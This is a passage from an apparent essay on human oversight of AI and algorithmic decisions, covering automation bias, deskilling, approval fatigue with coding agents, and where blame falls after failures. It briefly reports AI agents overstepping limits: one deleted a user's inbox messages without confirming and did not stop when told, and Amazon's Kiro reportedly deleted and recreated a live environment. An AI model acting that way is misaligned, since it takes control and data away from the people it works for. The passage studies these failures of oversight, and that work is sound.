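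The person deciding should also apply her principle to everyone it covers. If a judge says she is lenient because defendants are young, her leniency should not depend on their race. Comparing a few hundred of her decisions may show whether it does, which a single decision can't.

An evaluator can also accept the reviewer's goal and ask whether she could have achieved it with less reoffending. If a judge favours defendants under 23, the evaluator would leave her decisions about them unchanged and examine only her decisions about older defendants. If she imprisons older defendants with low risk scores and releases those with high ones, her concern for youth cannot explain it. She may have another legitimate reason, such as the seriousness of the crime. But if the people she releases reoffend more than those she would have released by following the scores, and no legitimate goal explains her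 choices, she is most likely misjudging risk.

These checks depend on a record of the reviewer's reasons. Virginia required judges to give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines. But the risk tool only added a lighter option to the sentences the guidelines already allowed, so a judge could reject its recommendation and send a low-risk defendant to prison without giving a reason.

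## Why do reviewers miss the system's mistakes?

A written reason lets an agency check a reviewer's decision to override the system, but it doesn't help with wrong recommendations that she accepted because she never doubted them. When researchers plant wrong recommendations in experiments, trained specialists accept many of them.

### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements come from breast screening. As Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had only simulated the product.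 They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists chose the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions probably helped on the other scans, so wrong ones may not account for the whole gap in accuracy. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but that the experiment can't show how large the effect is in ordinary screening.

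In another small experiment, experience seemed to protect people completely from the AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable either way, though each figure comes from only 30 readings.

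A reviewer can also miss a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

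Radiologists can miss more of an AI's errors and still find more cancers overall, if the AI helps them find more cancers than it causes them to miss. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI.

People also follow bad advice from other people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. They told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice reduced accuracy about equally in both groups. The radiologists in the study rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it just as much. An organisation therefore can't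 tell how much its reviewers depend on a system by asking them what they think of it.

The physicians differed widely. About 28 per cent of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, and another 28 per cent gave the right one in both. Because each person had only two such cases, luck accounts for some of this difference.

Training doesn't always prevent the problem. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, but those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without them. The trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

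### Seeing the answer first

When people see an answer before forming their own, their judgment tends to stay close to it, which is called anchoring. They may then look mainly for evidence that the first answer is right. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case, whereas software may give its advice before they look.

One precaution is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians (who still work under supervision) and 11 experienced physicians. With an AI's help, each classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal.

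The participants read that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests, but the researchers had set its answers by hand. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each heart sound with an on-screen picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

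Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so they caught 58 per cent of its mistakes there, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

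The participants partly made up for the failing AI, and were more accurate than it was in each of the last three blocks. But their answers were less accurate than the second group's unaided answers, which didn't get significantly worse as the experiment went on. People in the second group often gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, people who did so were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although those answers were no worse. Someone who believes a system is 96 per cent accurate may take each disagreement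 as a sign of their own mistake.

Only 12.5 per cent of the participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed.

The experiment left out much of what a doctor would normally know, such as the patient's vital signs and general appearance. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI always deteriorated in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the later answers. In the last block, nobody can separate the effect of the AI's errors from that of the mismatched pictures. The 12.5-point gap between the groups in that block is also little more than one recording per person. The results are weak evidence that answering first does harm, but they don't support the idea that it reliably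 protects people from a failing system.

An AI's label can also affect how people interpret later outcomes. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues with a fictitious disease. An AI labelled patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment that worked equally well for both groups. Doctors judged it more effective for patients labelled more sensitive. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, in which patients recovered just as often without the treatment. If this happens in practice, doctors may see outcomes that contradict the AI and still not learn that it is wrong.

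### Rejecting good advice

The participants who accepted the heart-sound AI's mistakes also rejected many of its right answers. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten, but the participants were right only 81 per cent of the time. To score that low, they must have rejected between about a tenth of its right answers, if they always missed its single error, and about a fifth, if they always caught it.

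*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for the tendency to reject a system's information. The radiologists in Rajpurkar's study showed a similar tendency when they gave the AI's output too little weight.

Repeated false alarms can make people dismiss correct warnings. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that 88 per cent of the model's alerts were false. A doctor who receives about seven false alerts for every true one has good reason to doubt the next alert, even if it is true. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A doctor who sees one patient at a time would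 struggle to notice either pattern.

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical makes them more willing to override the system, but no better at recognising its errors.

### When errors are rare

The heart-sound AI made its first mistake within ten recordings. A reviewer at work may wait much longer for one. If she checks 50 decisions a day from a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, she will meet one error every 20 working days on average. If she catches half of them, she will check carefully for about two months between corrections, and she may never hear about the errors she missed.

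The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among people who run industrial processes in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour when watching a display where very little happens.

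Bainbridge saw another irony in what happens when the machine fails. Operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they may need more skill than the ordinary job requires. But they have had less practice than people who do the job by hand every day.

Relying on a system for a long time may also make its errors harder to see. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, in which people relied on AI more over time when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

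### Losing the skill to check

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. According to Sánchez, they looked only at examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

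A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study doesn't show that AI caused it. The centres may have seen different patients in the two periods, or used the AI for different kinds of cases. Three months is also too short to tell whether any loss would last.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

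| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was the inexperienced group's improvement while using AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before they first used it.

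The trial is evidence against a large loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. It also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are among the growths that AI most helps doctors find, so it could have missed a loss of skill at spotting them. The conditions were different at the Polish centres, which had adopted AI as part of routine practice. Doctors there may have become used to waiting for a prompt, whereas the Norwegian doctors had to work without AI again.

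Neither study measured how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes. But a reviewer can correct a mistake only if she can reach the right answer herself, so a doctor who became less skilled at working without the AI would also catch fewer of its mistakes.

### Too many approvals

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer needs time to find mistakes. Suppose a benefits employee has 200 decisions to review in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She can check 48 properly and approve the other 152 unread, or spend less than two and a half minutes on each of the 200. Spatola argues that productivity targets and time pressure make it rational for officials to rely on the system. Fear of blame for a wrong override can also lead them to rely on it.

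People who supervise AI agents can face far more decisions than that. An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks by default for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

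The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 93 per cent of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share. Judging how well users review requests would require knowing which ones they refuse.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading each request defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

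About 77 per cent of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention if people can recognise the risky requests. But these answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share of people who have become less careful is probably higher than the survey found.

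Some requests are hard to judge however long the reviewer takes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do to their files. For instance, a request to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains.

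People also approve actions they never asked for when there are few requests and the descriptions are plain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on every action separately. Another group started by setting rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

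The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of this overreach than the group without them. Its members mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and then said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They faced about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for people who decided on every action, so a heavier load of requests can't explain why they did worse. They may have judged that an unrequested action was useful or harmless, or forgotten exactly what they had asked for.

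### When experienced users step in

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of its own users, in which new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users did so more often.

Users also interrupt more as they gain experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns, according to Anthropic's account in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users interrupt when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

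Experienced users interrupt more often, but they aren't necessarily more vigilant. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, and so has less need to interrupt. In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users have replaced a gate (approval before each action) with a switch (the ability to stop the system). Anthropic's figures also don't include the number of harmful actions that users failed to stop.

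Watching an agent helps only if the reviewer has time to intervene and the agent follows instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

A programmer who wants to change shared code usually submits a pull request, which a colleague can review before the change goes in. AI agents now write and submit pull requests too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in popular projects and found no recorded human review for 84 per cent. These had either no recorded review at all or reviews only from other agents, though a person may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

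Human review of agent-written code may be becoming more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at agent-written changes that projects had accepted. In mid-2025, over 50 per cent of them had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the share of unreviewed changes among those written by people, which held steady at about 14 per cent. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because they sampled different projects and Agarwal and colleagues left out rejected changes.

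More changes now get a review, but individual reviewers may be getting less careful. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The reviewers may have become less attentive, or the agents may have written better code.

AI-written code can also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Extra rounds might mean reviewers found more problems, or the agent needed more attempts to fix them. These counts don't measure what share of the faults reviewers caught.

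Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who requested the work was the only person who examined it for 40.1 per cent of agent-written changes, while 21.5 per cent of human-written changes had no independent reviewer. Developers know what they wanted, which helps them notice when the agent has done something else. But if their instructions rested on a mistake, they may repeat it when they check the result. They may also understand the code less well than if they had written it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students who used coding agents completed more tasks at first but understood the code less well.

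## Who is blamed when a reviewed decision goes wrong?

A programmer who approves an agent's faulty code, or a radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong suggestion, may have had little chance of noticing the mistake. If the mistake does harm, people often blame the person closest to the decision, even when others had more control over it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this pattern a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. An organisation may arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen unintentionally, from how engineers designed the system and how journalists report its failure. The paper covers public blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability.

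### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. A maintenance worker had also left the valves for the backup supply closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed the position of those valves.

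The operators had no direct reading of the water level either, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. This was in effect a false override, because the automatic response was right.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators did make the accident much worse, but the designers had left a crucial reading out of the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble. Elish argues that these people also had control over what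 happened, and that the coverage mostly overlooked them.

### The pilots of Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and left two relatively junior pilots in control. The flight computers also stopped preventing manoeuvres that could cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The pilots had enough height and time to recover by lowering the nose, as pilots are taught to do.

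The aircraft's design made the right correction seem wrong. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

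In 2012, French investigators attributed the crash of Flight 447 to a combination of technical and human causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this focus on pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed.

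AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal has since convicted Air France and Airbus, holding them "solely and entirely responsible" in a ruling on 21 May 2026. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, ruling that nobody could prove their mistakes had caused the crash. The appeal judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. Lawyers for the families had argued that both companies knew about the sensor problem and that the pilots had not been trained for such an emergency at high altitude. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that the agency's own investigation found that Airbus knew of problems with this type of sensor by 2002.

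The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding that the crew pushed the plane into a stall, unless the companies' failures fully explain what the crew did. The ruling is not final, because both companies said they would appeal. Each faces a fine of €225,000, which Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) equates to a few minutes of revenue. Still, the case suggests that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, since a court rejected the early account 17 years after the crash. Elish expects such zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident.

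### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, but video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

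Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published preliminary findings that the software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. The car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic braking system, which did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Reporting that Elish cites suggests that this system would otherwise have stopped the car in time.

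Avery recounts in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* that a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

The driver had more control over the car than the captain of the USS John S. McCain had over his ship's steering. Police said she had been streaming a television programme, and someone watching the road might have braked. But Uber chose to run the car with Volvo's automatic emergency braking turned off and to rely on one person to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happened. Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people do that job badly. Google had already given up on cars that hand control to a driver in difficult moments, because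 it did not think it could solve the handover problem.

### When the machine takes the blame

Elish chose Three Mile Island and Flight 447 to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Each began when a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands. The machine then delivered radiation while its display indicated that it hadn't, so the technician gave the dose again.

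The technicians' typing errors had triggered the overdoses, yet the New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish offers two explanations for why the blame fell on the machine and its maker. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the software. The technicians also could not have known anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators knew they had an emergency, which made it easier to think they should have handled it.

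If Elish is right, a reviewer is more likely to be blamed when the system gives her a confusing warning than when it fails with no visible sign. The warning makes it look as though she had a chance to act, even if she could not have understood it.

### "User error" at Amazon

The company that builds a system can also influence where blame falls. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption the previous December to a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes by itself, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The agent reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator,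 and nobody had to check its changes first. Employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the disruption was extremely limited, affecting only a service for tracking cloud spending in one of 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. Amazon called the report of a second incident entirely false. It told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

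A similar dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it. It said its systems had let an engineering team's error do more damage than it should have. Amazon also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

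Both accounts of the December outage are consistent with engineers giving Kiro too much access and Kiro then doing something destructive with it. Tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, which supports Amazon's account. But an engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted a working environment, which is a reason to count Kiro's choice as a cause too.

Amazon was both the provider and the deployer of Kiro, which it also sells to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the product. That explanation could still be true, but Amazon later required a second person to review changes that need access to live systems. The new rule makes most sense if the earlier process relied too much on one engineer being careful.

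### Experiments on blame

Real accidents differ in too many ways to show what makes people blame the operator, so experimenters can instead change one detail at a time in a story about an accident and see whether readers assign blame differently.

Avery asked people eligible for jury service to assign fault after a machine had handed control to a person and harm had followed. One set of experiments involved a crash by a partly self-driving car, and the other a bail decision in which a judge used a racially biased algorithm. In both, participants put most of the fault on the person who received the handover, rather than on the machine, its developers or the company. They did so even when the person had so little chance of coping that meeting any reasonable standard of care seemed impossible. The result was the same whether participants were asked about blame, cause or legal liability.

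When one person handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally, but when a machine handed over to a person, they put more of it on the person. Avery calls this "fumble bias" and suggests that people find it easier to fault someone who can act morally than a machine that can't. Participants assigned more fault to those they saw as more capable of moral action. But developers received less of the fault than drivers, who are no more capable of moral action, so being nearest to the harm also seems to matter. In a further study, teaching participants about the difficulty of handovers may have partly corrected the bias.

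*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two online experiments with 780 people. Participants read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient who then died. They rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no role once the system was running. The first two arrangements correspond to Baum and Laux's gate and switch. Participants rated the nurse's responsibility almost the same in both, although a person who must approve every decision has more chances to stop a bad one. The ratings were very different when she had no role, with a gap of more than 1.39 standard deviations. Ratings of the AI system hardly changed across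 the three versions.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital had set up the system in a way that allowed meaningful control. Meaningful control required the system to respond to the considerations that the people in charge would think decisive. It also required at least one person to understand the system's abilities, limits and likely effects. When the hospital failed to meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they didn't hold the nurse any less responsible.

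The abstract describes the effect on the designers and the board as pronounced, but the effect accounted for only about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The result for the nurse is more troubling for reviewers, because evidence of bad design added blame for the designers and the board without changing hers. Elish's metaphor, in which the operator absorbs an impact that would otherwise reach someone else, suggests that exposing bad design should relieve the operator of some blame.

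### How responsible reviewers feel

Reviewers may judge their own responsibility differently than onlookers do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and a support system let participants choose from all six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. In the first nine emergencies, the available responses always included the safe one. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever participants did, and they then rated how responsible they were.

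People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They could still reject it, but people in all groups rarely rejected the options they were given. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, even though the system had ruled out most of their choices. Only the restriction to a single option improved people's decisions.

The paper is inconsistent about whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ. The conclusion that people without a choice felt less responsible is therefore better supported than the conclusion that they blamed the AI.

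The experiments seem to conflict over whether people who have less control also bear less responsibility. In the triage study, poor conditions for control did not reduce the blame placed on the nurse, and Avery's participants blamed people who could hardly have coped. But Faas and colleagues' participants felt less responsible when the system chose for them. This may be partly because they were judging themselves and had experienced the restriction instead of reading about it.

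The findings may also share a pattern. Participants' judgments depended strongly on whether a person had any role or more than one option, but hardly on whether the person was an approver or a monitor, or had two options or six. If people mainly ask whether someone could have done something, a reviewer with a little control will attract nearly as much blame as one with a lot. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer reviewers a pseudo-choice, an extra option that could never resolve the problem. None of the studies tested professionals in their own jobs, so it is uncertain how strongly this pattern holds at work.

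### Cover for Kentucky's judges

People who expect blame may also change their decisions to avoid it. Some evidence comes from Kentucky, where a court officer would phone a judge with details about a defendant. These could already include whether a points system rated the defendant's risk of misconduct as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the points system unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

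*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 of these decisions. Before the law, judges released about 31 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, whose treatment hardly changed.

Albright then looked at defendants on either side of the cutoff. The points ran from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counted as high risk. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the first received a recommendation for release. The two also carried different risk labels, and people just above the cutoff were more likely to have a past felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the old gap in release rates from the new one:

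| At the cutoff | Extra chance of release without money bail for moderate-risk defendants |
|---|---|
| Before the recommendations | 6.5 points |
| After the recommendations | 12.7 points |
| Difference | 6.2 points |

Of defendants with 14 points, 16 per cent received this kind of release, so a rise of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 per cent. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the rest, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased this kind of release by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cutoff.

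A second check covered people who faced minor charges and had none of the risk factors in the points system. A judge could already see that they were low-risk, so the label added no information. Releases without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

If the recommendations told judges little that they did not already know, something else must explain the change. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a defendant will commit misconduct if she releases him without money bail, and expects 10 units of blame if he does. Her expected blame is 1.5. Money bail would leave him in jail half the time, and she considers each detention as bad as 2 units of blame, which averages to 1, so she sets money bail. If the legislature then recommends release, she can point to the recommendation,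 and the blame for misconduct falls from 10 to 6. Her expected blame for release falls to 0.9, so she releases him without money bail, although she still estimates his risk at 15 per cent.

The units in this example are invented, and Albright did not measure blame. Judges might instead have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, taken the recommendation as guidance on how much risk was acceptable, or wanted to avoid giving a reason. Some anecdotes favour her explanation, though. Judges in New York routinely said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail did not match his risk assessment.

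In Kentucky, blame shifted from the judge towards the people who wrote the recommendation. A judge who keeps low-risk people in jail to protect her career may make better decisions if someone else shares the blame for a bad outcome.

### Deferring against her own judgement

The same protection can lead a reviewer to approve a decision that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the system's recommendation is mistaken. If she overrides it and turns out to be wrong, she alone takes the blame, which costs her 10 units. If she follows it and it is wrong, she shares the blame with the system and its makers, and her part is 3 units. Nobody blames her for a correct decision. Her expected costs are

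overriding: 0.4 × 10 = 4

deferring: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8

She minimises blame by deferring. If her estimate of the risk is right, deferring in 100 cases like this one would produce about 60 wrong decisions and overriding about 40, so protecting herself would add about 20 errors.

More generally, let q be the probability that the system is wrong, B the blame for a failed override and S her share of the blame for following a wrong recommendation. She is safer overriding only if qS is larger than (1 − q)B, which means that

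q > B/(B + S)

With B at 10 and S at 3, she would have to be about 77 per cent sure that the system was wrong. With equal blame for both mistakes, 50 per cent would be enough. Only the ratio matters, so halving the punishment for every mistake would leave her just as reluctant to override. If the deployer punished her more for following a wrong recommendation than for a failed override, she would override some recommendations she thought were probably right.

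Blame changes how readily a reviewer overrides the system (her response bias, in signal detection terms) but doesn't change how well she can tell when it is wrong (her sensitivity). Fewer overrides could improve accuracy when reviewers are overconfident. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions by overriding the algorithm, and some fear of overriding might have helped them. But blame also discourages good overrides, including those based on decisive information that the system lacks.

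It is unclear how large the gap between B and S is in practice. The triage experiments measured blame for an error that began with the machine, so they can't show whether a nurse would be blamed more for overruling a correct classification. They do suggest that a reviewer can be blamed for accepting a bad recommendation, so one who defers to avoid blame may get less protection than she expects.

The blame a reviewer can expect also depends on which mistakes people are likely to discover. If a benefits employee overrides a fraud warning and pays a claimant who turns out to be a fraudster, the record shows both the warning and her decision. If she follows the warning and refuses an honest claimant who never appeals, probably nobody will find out, so she can expect almost no blame, even if everyone would condemn the refusal if they knew about it.

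## When does human review transfer liability without giving control?

A reviewer who defers to avoid blame could have decided otherwise. The supervisor who approves 500 benefit decisions with one click, and cannot open the files, never had that chance. If people blame her for a wrong decision anyway, human review has made her liable for something she did not control. The argument that this happens has four steps:

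1. It is fair to hold a person answerable for an error only if she could have recognised and prevented it.
2. Some reviewers lack the information, time, skill or authority to do so.
3. Their organisations still name them as the people who decide.
4. Human review therefore gives these people liability without control.

The supervisor fits every step. Most reviewers are harder to place, and each step needs some qualification.

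### Testing the steps

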